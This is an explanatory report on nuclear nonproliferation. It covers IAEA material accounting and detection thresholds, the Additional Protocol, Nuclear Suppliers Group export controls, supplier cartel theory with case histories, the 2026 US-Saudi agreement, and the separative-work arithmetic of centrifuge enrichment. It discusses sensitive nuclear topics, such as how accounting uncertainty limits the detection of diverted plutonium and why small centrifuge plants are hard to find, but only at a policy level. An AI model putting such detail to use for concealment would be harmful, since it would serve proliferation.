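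When the numbers don't match, the IAEA asks the state to explain. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the matter goes to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member governments. The Board can ask for a fuller assessment, as it did before the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It can also find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA defines non-compliance as a violation of the safeguards agreement, with no scale of seriousness, which leaves Board members plenty of room to decide on political grounds.

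### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the IAEA plans its work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for material lost in manufacture. How quickly inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing depends on how long a state would need to turn it into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The detection goals below come from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005), and the other figures come from the IAEA.

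| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

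The IAEA may relax the detection goals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

### A worked example

The basic sum in nuclear accounting is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the amount expected from the records, and the closing stock is what the operator measures. At an ordinary power reactor the material comes in whole fuel assemblies, so inspectors can count them and the MUF should be zero. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel. Plutonium then sits in tanks, sticks to pipes and ends up in sludge and scrap, so some MUF is normal even when everybody is honest.

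The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and checks its books against a stocktake annually, that is a standard deviation of 80 kg. Even if nobody has taken anything, measurement error will make the books and the stocktake disagree by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

Inspectors therefore have to set their alarm threshold well above 80 kg. If they accept a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest operator, the threshold is about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. But someone who took exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 132 kg, for a total of 264 kg, which is about 3.3 standard deviations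 or 33 significant quantities. Taking a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6.

The example resembles a real plant. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that Marvin Miller of MIT did the same calculation in 1990 for the Rokkasho plant in Japan and got 246 kg.

One remedy is to take stock more often. With weekly stocktakes, only about 154 kg of plutonium passes through the plant between them, and the same formula gives a threshold of about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate the material in the pipes while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. The operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, and European inspectors described their system in 2001 as fully operational. A few years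 later, a broken pipe at Thorp spilled about 190 kg of plutonium in solution, and the plant's accountants noticed an anomaly only eight months after the leak began.

Lyman's other cases were less dramatic but lasted longer. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because plutonium powder was sticking inside the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure the powder directly, but the operator resisted until an outside group made the discrepancy public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million, and the operator didn't get the MUF below 10 kg until late 1996. Lyman argues that for years the IAEA had no way to rule out diversion, not that anyone diverted the plutonium.

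### What seals and cameras add

The 264 kg figure applies only to accounting. A thief or a government would also have to get the plutonium out of a heavily shielded building and past the IAEA's monitoring equipment. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements in and out of stores and ponds. Inspectors call this containment and surveillance, and it lets them rely on an old measurement as long as nothing has disturbed the material since. In 2025 they verified more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

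Seals and cameras don't measure the material, though. If a camera fails or inspectors lose access, they have to measure the material again, and those measurements contain errors. This is why the IAEA's first aim on returning to Iran was to check whether its seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

The IAEA never really disputed the arithmetic. For a time it used a looser accounting goal, based on what instruments could detect at a given plant, but the term had disappeared from its criteria by 1991. Lyman suspects that dropping it may have served to hide "embarrassingly poor capabilities". The 1 per cent standard dates from the 1970s, and the IAEA still lists it. IAEA officials have put more weight on judging each state as a whole, although the IAEA (2014) insisted that material accounting would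 stay at the core. The IAEA generally defends its safeguards by arguing that absolute assurance is impossible, and that they work by deterrence, because a government can't be sure that a diversion would go undetected.

That defence is reasonable for most countries, which have reactors but no reprocessing plant. It is weaker for the few large plants where plutonium is in liquid or powder form. Lyman points out that the designers of the Rokkasho system credited its success mainly to "open and full cooperation" between Japan, the operator and the IAEA. A government planning to divert plutonium would not cooperate like that.

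### Iraq before 1991

Accounting for declared material, however precise, cannot detect a bomb programme that uses other material. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared reactor fuel while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment and on a weapon in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the inspectors had never heard of.

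Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply, so it lands in a different collector. The United States had used the method for its first bomb, then abandoned it because it was slow and used a lot of electricity. Few people expected anyone to revive it. The outside world learned the size of Iraq's programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that safeguards had largely missed the programme.

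This failure was partly a matter of habit. A comprehensive safeguards agreement has always covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, but in practice the IAEA concentrated on the places that states had listed. It also had few means of finding any others.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the Protocol must declare much more, including its uranium mines, the location of certain nuclear waste, and every building on a nuclear site. The last requirement would have covered the secret buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, to resolve questions about its declarations.

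At such places inspectors can take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Enrichment and reprocessing leave traces that are very hard to clean up, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in as little as a trillionth of a gram of uranium. The proportions of the isotopes show whether someone has enriched uranium there, and how far.

Adopting the Protocol is voluntary. On 30 June 2025, 144 states had it in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The 144 include the five nuclear-weapon states and India, none of which has a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

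The IAEA's conclusions reflect this difference. For 2024 it found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, all of which had both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. For another 61 states with both, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, generally because it was still evaluating whether they also had undeclared material. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about 13 states that have little or no nuclear material and still have an old form of agreement that requires very little of them.

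The IAEA now also estimates how quickly each state could obtain one significant quantity by any plausible route, and concentrates on the fastest routes and the most sensitive material. So far it has applied its latest method to 45 states, in all of which it had already concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. In almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

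Some governments still refuse the Protocol. The nuclear deal that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 doesn't require it, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thinks the substitute arrangements come close to it. Inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Short notice would not have exposed Iraq's undeclared sites, because the inspectors didn't know where to go.

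Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that even the full Protocol can't ensure inspectors find every secret plant, and a small centrifuge plant is particularly easy to hide.

### Whether AI favours hiding or finding

Allison and Herzog expect language models to help states hide a weapons programme by replacing some of the hands-on expertise it needs, for example in designing centrifuge plants. They also expect 3D printing to let states make parts that they would otherwise have to buy abroad. AI can help detect such programmes too, by searching satellite images, flagging odd purchases in trade data and reviewing camera footage. The two worry mainly about pace, because companies improve general-purpose AI continuously for commercial reasons, whereas inspectors have tended to get new tools and powers in jumps, after a crisis such as Iraq.

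Their model gives concealment a score *P* and detection a score *D*. The Relative Advantage Index is *P* − *D*, and the higher it is, the less likely a secret programme is to be detected. *P* starts at 20 and rises along an S-curve towards 120. *D* starts at 50 and gains 9 points over ten years, or 32 with a "moonshot" of early, expensive upgrades. In the model, states make one secret attempt every twenty years on average, equivalent to ten capable states each having a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in a given year. In some runs, attempts become up to four times as frequent once hiding looks easy. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

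| Concealment technology initially doubles every | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, they think governments would get more from restricting the technology itself, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and from reducing states' reasons to want a bomb. The slowest scenario assumes that AI models stop improving at about the level of a capable graduate student. Models in 2026 are well past that, so the lower two rows deserve more attention.

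They offer the index as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and the percentages depend heavily on the chosen scores. Concealment can reach 120, while detection stops at 82 even with the moonshot, so detection is bound to lose if AI moves fast enough. The starting scores favour detection. With *D* 30 points ahead, the formula makes discovery of a secret programme practically certain today, which is hard to reconcile with Iraq's record in the 1980s.

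Montgomery doubts that states will easily build new technologies into their nuclear programmes, since complexity and weak institutions slowed many earlier ones. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to work with it. But they cap the concealment score because a state still has to physically produce the fissile material, however good its AI is.

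## Export controls and the market for nuclear technology

Export controls apply while a government is still trying to buy the plant to make fissile material, whereas inspectors look for material it already has. By Gheorghe's count, trade between states contributed to eight of the ten successful nuclear weapons programmes, all except the American and the British.

### Selling reactors in order to control them

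The United States at first refused to sell nuclear technology, and its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted cooperation even with Britain and Canada, its wartime partners. But Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden knew enough to build reactors and were largely willing to export them. An attempt to put all nuclear trade under a United Nations monopoly failed. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear help to countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union soon started a similar programme. Both governments had concluded that someone would sell these countries reactors, and that the seller would have some say over how the reactors were used.

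Indian officials used the competition among suppliers to their advantage. After France agreed in 1951 to help India work towards a research reactor, Indian officials told other Western suppliers that foreign governments were interested, without saying which. A British official worried about "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain gave India designs for a better reactor and more control over it. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, visited Moscow that year, while American officials were arranging their own sale. Canada and the United States then supplied a larger reactor called CIRUS. It came without IAEA safeguards, partly because the parties had agreed the sale before the IAEA existed (Stewart 2025, *Finally a functional regime*). India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from CIRUS.

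### From the Zangger Committee to the London meetings

The NPT's rule against exports without safeguards covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissile material, but the treaty doesn't say which equipment that is. Between 1971 and 1974 a group of exporting states, the Zangger Committee, drew up a "trigger list", so called because selling anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The list was short, and the committee included only NPT members, which left out France.

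India's nuclear test persuaded Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that existing export controls were too weak. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London, and they quickly agreed on most of the guidelines for nuclear sales. A buyer had to promise not to use its purchases for explosions, to guard them properly, and to ask the supplier before reselling them. A plant bought under the guidelines could not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's permission. The suppliers also promised each other "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

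They could not agree on full-scope safeguards, which require a buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, including those it built itself. Without this condition, a government can run an imported, inspected power station and build its own uninspected weapons plant next door. According to Stewart, British officials thought in September 1975 that four of the seven were in favour and two more would follow if France did. France refused because it considered any link between exports and the NPT discriminatory.

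Fifteen governments published the guidelines in February 1978, and then the group stopped meeting until 1991. Stewart finds in the British archives that the members deliberately let the meetings lapse because they couldn't settle the dispute over full-scope safeguards. The pause delayed controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses and weren't on any list. British officials knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying such goods, but without a forum in which to raise the problem, suppliers took several years to coordinate controls on just a few of them.

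The discovery of Iraq's secret programme brought the suppliers back together. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted a second list, for dual-use items such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. It also began to require full-scope safeguards for nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Two years later the members promised to approve a sale only when satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer had joined the NPT, as Iraq had.

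### How a government handles one application

A manufacturer might get a foreign order for radiation-shielding windows, which let workers see the radioactive material they are handling by remote control. Civilian laboratories use these windows, but a weapons laboratory could too, so advanced models are on the dual-use list.

The manufacturer applies for a licence to its own government, not to the NSG. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle the rest. Officials first check whether the windows meet the technical thresholds in the list, since ordinary ones may need no licence. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, says they then consider whether the windows suit the buyer's stated use, whether the buyer has taken part in secret purchasing before, and whether the buyer's country has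 export controls good enough to stop someone passing the goods on. Officials can also refuse an unlisted item if they have reason to think it is for a weapons programme.

They also check for earlier refusals. Members report denied exports to each other, partly through a secure online portal. A government considering the same sale to the same buyer is expected to consult the one that refused. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. Without it, a buyer refused by one country could try another.

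Orders for reactor parts or centrifuges have stricter conditions. The buyer's government has to give the assurances agreed in the 1970s and have full-scope safeguards. For enrichment or reprocessing equipment, the government should also have the Additional Protocol in force.

None of this is binding in international law. The NSG has 48 members and changes its guidelines only by consensus, and each member then has to write the changes into its own law. Nobody checks whether members apply the rules correctly. As Reitmann explains, the NSG does not decide collectively on individual exports. A single member can block a change to the rules or an exemption from them (such as the one the group gave India in 2008), but it can't stop another member from issuing a licence. This contradicts Gheorghe's description of a supplier cartel in which one member's objection is enough to stop a sale.

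Members share information less well now that relations between some of them have broken down, and the members have never agreed to give the IAEA their records of denied exports. Developing countries, meanwhile, complain that the controls infringe their right to peaceful technology (Maletta 2025). The available figures give this complaint limited support. Reitmann notes that export controls of all kinds covered 2 per cent of the European Union's exports in 2022 and blocked 0.04 per cent, or about one-fiftieth of the controlled trade. These figures do not count customers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

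### Suppliers, buyers and thwarters

Gheorghe's theory of proliferation has three kinds of actor. Suppliers want market share. Buyers want technology, and some also want a bomb or the means to build one quickly. The great powers act as "thwarters", trying to stop suppliers from selling what a bomb requires, though they may sell reactors themselves.

Competition among suppliers lowers the price, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme. It can also get the buyer a larger reactor, whose used fuel contains more plutonium. Conditions of sale become looser, because suppliers known for strict inspection lose contracts to more lenient ones. The buyer benefits even when it negotiates with a single supplier, since both sides know there are others.

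Gheorghe illustrates the buyer's advantage with some arithmetic. A buyer with access to ten suppliers that pits four of them against each other can choose the four in

10! / (4! × 6!) = 210

ways. With seven suppliers the number falls to 35. It's a vivid figure but a poor measure of bargaining power. A buyer that invited all ten suppliers to bid would have only one combination, although the competition would be at its fiercest. What the buyer really needs is a second seller willing to offer easier terms, and a cartel has to make sure there isn't one.

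According to the theory, the great powers' ability to organise such a cartel depends on how many of them there are and how intensely they compete over security. A single great power has no equal to obstruct it. Two can each control the suppliers in their own camp if they are on tolerable terms. Three or more will struggle to agree on rules or punishments, and each will be tempted to leave the work to the others.

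| Great powers | Rivalry between them | Control of the market | Spread of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | none | very strong | levels off |
| Two | mild | strong | slows |
| Several | mild | limited | rises moderately |
| Two | intense | weak | rises steeply |
| Several | intense | very weak | rises sharply |

The theory fits the slowdown in new nuclear-armed states after 1974, when the superpowers' rivalry eased, and the plateau under American dominance, but less well than it first appears. Three of the seven early entrants had tested by 1952, when hardly any nuclear market existed. Gheorghe calls the NSG of the later Cold War highly effective, yet it did not meet for most of that time. Its published guidelines still applied, and sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants did collapse, but Stewart's history suggests that this was often due to American pressure on particular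 governments, with the group playing a smaller part.

The trade data are also incomplete because Gheorghe counts sales of whole plants but not of components, which Pakistan and Iraq relied on heavily. The physicist Scott Kemp has argued that a state can build simple centrifuges without importing much.

### Why members of a cartel cheat

Any cartel has trouble with its own members, because each does best if the others keep the rules and it doesn't. Suppose two suppliers are bidding for a reactor contract worth 100 to the winner, and a sale without full-scope safeguards creates a danger of proliferation that harms each of them by 20. If both insist on safeguards, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. If only one drops the demand, it is certain to win and gets 80, while the other gets −20. If both drop it, each again has an even chance but also bears the harm, so each can expect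 30.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Verdier's model. A supplier does better by undercutting whether its rival obeys the rules (80 instead of 50) or undercuts too (30 instead of −20). To keep one supplier obeying the rules while the other does, somebody has to offer a reward or threaten a penalty worth more than 30.

The United States used both money and political pressure to influence nuclear exports. France agreed to withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant to South Korea if it was compensated, and later cancelled a plant for Pakistan under American pressure. Subsidies also helped the United States win contracts that might have gone to less demanding suppliers. It used export finance and political pressure to beat a British bid for a South Korean power station, although the British reactor would have run on natural uranium and made South Korea less dependent on American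 fuel. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, an article in *Foreign Policy* from the mid-1970s, argued that government subsidies and financial incentives were more practical than a free market. It also argued that a cartel could control exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants and so make a bomb more expensive, but might drive some buyers to develop the technology themselves.

Competition among suppliers can even help enforce the rules. Choi (2012), in *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, compares three export markets of the 1960s and 1970s. Canada and the United States competed hard for India and relaxed their safeguards demands. The Soviet Union faced almost no competition in North Korea and paid little attention to what its customer might do. In South Korea, where competition was moderate, the United States persuaded Canada to adopt strict conditions and held France back. A supplier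 that has accepted strict terms has a commercial reason to police its rivals, because it could lose the sale to one that hasn't. Three cases can't establish how much competition is ideal, but they are evidence against the idea that fewer suppliers always means less danger.

### Romania

In March 1967 Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders that the country had no plans to build nuclear weapons because it couldn't, and added, "If it could, it probably would." Nicolae Ceaușescu's government was by then planning to buy power reactors and a reprocessing plant. That December the Soviet Union offered a reactor on condition that Romania use Soviet fuel and return it afterwards, which would have left no plutonium behind.

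Romania had other offers. It had already played Britain off against France to get a small research reactor, and it later negotiated for power stations with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Canada's terms were so generous that the head of the Canadian reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada won the contract for five reactors, of a type that produces more plutonium than the Soviet type.

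Ceaușescu's government also wanted hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from used fuel. It negotiated with an American company while sounding out Britain, France, Sweden and West Germany. In 1978 a French firm supplied them, at a much lower price and with less intrusive inspections than the Americans wanted. Romanian scientists used the cells in 1985 to extract plutonium, a small step towards a bomb.

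The case supports Gheorghe's account of how buyers behave. It is weaker evidence for the power of the cartel, because France sold the hot cells the same year it joined in publishing the guidelines. Romania did stop buying such technology from the West after that, which Gheorghe attributes to fear of full-scope safeguards. The reason the effort finally ended is less clear. Ceaușescu fell in December 1989, just before the period of American dominance that Gheorghe credits, and the new leaders wanted a civilian programme. The industry was also shrinking, and by 1996 more than four-fifths of the suppliers Romania had counted on had left the nuclear business.

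### West Germany and Brazil

In June 1975, a few weeks after the London meetings began, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil the whole fuel cycle: up to eight power reactors, an enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. Brazil had refused to join the NPT.

American policy had helped turn Brazil toward West Germany. An American company was building Brazil's first nuclear power station, but in 1974 the United States, short of enrichment capacity, stopped guaranteeing fuel for new reactors abroad. Brazil had also sought help from France, Israel and Japan, so it was the kind of buyer Gheorghe describes. West German industry had few orders at home and could offer what American companies could not.

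The United States objected, and in 1977 President Carter pressed West Germany to cancel the sensitive parts of the deal. West Germany refused, but announced that it would not license any more exports of reprocessing plants. It had also required IAEA safeguards on everything it sold and on any copies Brazil made of the technology. The cartel failed to stop the sale, but it probably helped prevent another one like it.

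Brazil got little from the agreement. The West German enrichment process, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles at high speed, used enormous amounts of electricity and never worked commercially. Brazil ran into a debt crisis, and by 2000 it had finished only one of the reactors. Its navy secretly developed centrifuges outside the agreement and its safeguards, and in 1987 the government announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. Controlling the open market would not have prevented that, though Brazil never built a bomb.

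### Russia and China as sellers

Gheorghe expected the cartel to weaken as Russia and China challenged American dominance. Both now compete for reactor orders, on rather different terms.

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has been building power stations in Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and India. It prefers to include fuel for the reactor's whole lifetime in the contract, and since 2010 it has offered to build, own and operate the plant, as it does in Turkey. Gheorghe considers this a way to prevent proliferation, since a country that gets its fuel from Russia has less need to enrich uranium. Rosatom also has a commercial reason not to sell enrichment plants, because a customer that could enrich its own uranium would buy less Russian fuel.

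China's exports of power reactors have gone to Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards. The NSG's guidelines have required such safeguards since 1992, with an exception for supply agreements made before then. China claimed this exception in 2004, but other members replied that the document it cited was not a supply agreement. Russia had already used the same exception, and another for urgent reactor safety, for sales to India, and other members had raised similar objections. The objections changed little because the group cannot overrule a member.

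### The agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia

By 2014, according to Gheorghe, Saudi Arabia was the only state still seeking the means to build a bomb quickly. It plans to build two large power reactors and has invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. It also wants to make its own fuel. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

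The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated for more than a decade before signing their nuclear agreement in July 2026. American negotiators had wanted Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009, to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands.

The agreement sets out steps that could lead to enrichment, though it does not authorise it outright. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, the two governments must complete a two-year joint study and then agree in writing before anyone enriches uranium covered by the agreement. The initial limit would be 5 per cent uranium-235, as in ordinary reactor fuel. After a second study they could raise it to 20 per cent, by which point most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done.

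The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. One option is a "black box" plant in Saudi Arabia, which Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff see the machinery. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, notes that Washington has not explained how it would keep the information from leaking or secure the plant in a war. Davenport also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. The published text contains no such clause, but the administration gave Congress two confidential side letters.

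Any transfer would test the NSG's rules. Since 2011 its guidelines for enrichment exports have required the buyer to have an Additional Protocol or, until it does, "appropriate safeguards agreements" in cooperation with the IAEA. American officials could argue that their special inspection arrangement with Saudi Arabia qualifies, because the IAEA's Board has to approve it. But the arrangement is a weak substitute for the Protocol, because it covers only sites used for cooperation with the United States.

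In 2019 Gheorghe predicted that China would offer Saudi Arabia lenient terms, and that the United States and Russia would then relax theirs. Instead, the United States relaxed its terms first. Supporters of the agreement often say that Russia or China would have sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, but neither has done so. Fear of losing the customer may have been enough to make the United States undercut the cartel it did the most to build.

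President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. He said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. In September, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that House Democrats had introduced a resolution to block it. The agreement comes into force unless Congress acts within the review period, and AGSI, in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (3 December 2026), expected it to come into force later that month. It would last thirty years, though the Democrats who take control of Congress in January could make it hard to carry out. The administration promises large orders for American companies. The Bush administration made the same promise about its nuclear agreement with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since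 that deal took effect in 2008.

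## The gas centrifuge and the limits of equipment controls

Supplier controls work best on equipment that is large, expensive and made by few companies. Until the 1960s, enrichment plants roughly fit that description. The gas centrifuge made them so much smaller and cheaper that a government might build one itself if every seller refused.

### From Oak Ridge to a school cafeteria

The wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, pumped uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 got through slightly more often, but each barrier made so little difference that the gas had to pass through thousands of them. The plant covered 44 acres under one roof, had some 12,000 workers at its wartime peak and, by 1945, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit (Kemp 2014, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, quoted in Milan 2025, *Progress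 in uranium enrichment for weapons*).

A centrifuge spins the gas instead. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many of them into a cascade. The machines still use far less electricity than the pumps did. Kemp estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run off a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, puts the cost of developing enrichment on a meaningful scale at a few hundred million dollars or more, even with stolen designs. Much of the gap is probably because Kemp's figure covers a plant and Acton's a whole programme, but many governments could afford either.

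Such a plant is also hard to find. A reactor gives off heat that satellites can detect and releases traces into the environment. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp writes that centrifuge plants have no such signatures, and the record of detection is poor. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957. American intelligence was watching the Soviet weapons programme intensely, but learned of the plant some 34 years later, from the Russians. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, is less pessimistic, because heat from the building probably helped analysts find North Korea's secret plant at Kangson. The IAEA's swabs help only once an inspector is inside the right building.

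### Why most of the work comes early

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* explains that these express effort, not energy, although a course note from MIT adds that both energy use and cost rise in proportion to them. The formula is:

S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

*F* is the mass of uranium fed into the plant, *P* the mass of enriched product and *W* the mass of depleted waste, all in kilograms. Each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream, so 5 per cent is 0.05. *V*, the value function, is lowest for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either one, so *S* measures how much sorting the plant has done.

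Take 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, made from natural uranium with 0.3 per cent left in the waste. The plant needs about 218 kg of feed and discards 217 kg, so:

S = (1 × 1.758) + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 units

The same formula, with the waste held at 0.3 per cent throughout, gives the effort already spent at each level on the way.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
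|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 137 units | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

The shares in the last column follow from the masses in the second. At the start, the plant has to process 218 kg of uranium that contains only about 1.5 kg of uranium-235. By 5 per cent enrichment it has discarded more than nine-tenths of that mass, and by 20 per cent there is very little left to process. The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 the operator is willing to waste, but the overall pattern stays the same. This pattern is the reason Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent caused so much alarm.

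Uranium at 5 per cent is ordinary reactor fuel, so a country that makes its own fuel has done most of the work towards a bomb without breaking any rule. The enrichment plant matters even more than the stock of enriched uranium. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching each kilogram to 5 per cent takes about 7 units, or around 144,000 units a year in total. One significant quantity, the IAEA's yardstick for a bomb's worth, takes about 5,400. A plant big enough to supply a single reactor could therefore, in theory, produce more than twenty bombs' worth a year if its owner repurposed it. Specialists use the term latency for having the means to build a bomb fairly quickly without having built one.

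Reprocessing also creates latency, but governments found it easier to discourage than enrichment because it makes little economic sense for most power programmes. Most reactors need enriched fuel, and Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* points out that centrifuges are the most efficient way to make it, so no one is likely to abandon them. American policy unintentionally made enrichment harder to discourage. To keep plutonium scarce, Washington promoted reactors that were poor at making it, but those reactors run on enriched uranium. When the United States ran short of enrichment capacity in the 1970s, its customers had a respectable reason to want their own plants.

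Several proposals aim to remove that reason, but Kemp doubts that they would help much. An international fuel bank insures against supply cut-offs, which have been rare in the fuel market, and few governments would give up the right to enrich in exchange for it. Shared ownership of a plant makes misusing it more politically damaging, but the host country could still seize the plant and have enough material for a weapon within days.

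### An early attempt at secrecy

American officials saw the danger almost at once. In 1960 John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a centrifuge plant could be "simply housed" and would use relatively little power. According to the National Security Archive, the commission was tightening secrecy at home while Dutch and West German work remained uncontrolled, and Brazil had already bought some machines. American delegations persuaded the Western programmes to classify their research.

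It was too late, largely because of the commission's own actions. Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war, had reproduced it in the United States under contract, and the government had released the reports on that work. Kemp counts nine countries with successful programmes within a decade.

Even if the reports had stayed secret, denial would probably have weakened with time. The basic centrifuge of 1960 is still good enough for a weapons programme, while ordinary industry has improved enormously, so work that once needed advanced workshops is now routine engineering. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 states can make at least some of the dual-use components found in nuclear facilities. Suppliers can respond by adding ordinary goods to their control lists, but each addition restricts more legitimate trade. Refusing unlisted items on suspicion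 works only if somebody knows that the programme exists.

### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp studied centrifuge development in twenty countries to test whether equipment controls had ever been much of an obstacle. The work draws on once-secret American and British government studies. Kemp's team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

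Seventeen of the twenty countries started with small, simple machines of a kind that export restrictions do not effectively control. Fourteen developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. In the cases Kemp could date, getting a basic machine ready for mass production took an average of 25 months, plus or minus 11. The American and British programmes that began in 1960 took about fifteen months, with never more than fifteen technical staff, who knew almost nothing about centrifuges beforehand. Australia was the slowest of the countries working alone, at almost six years, but its team never had more than six people.

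Kemp concludes that nearly any country, including many developing ones, could now build simple centrifuges, and that governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want a bomb.

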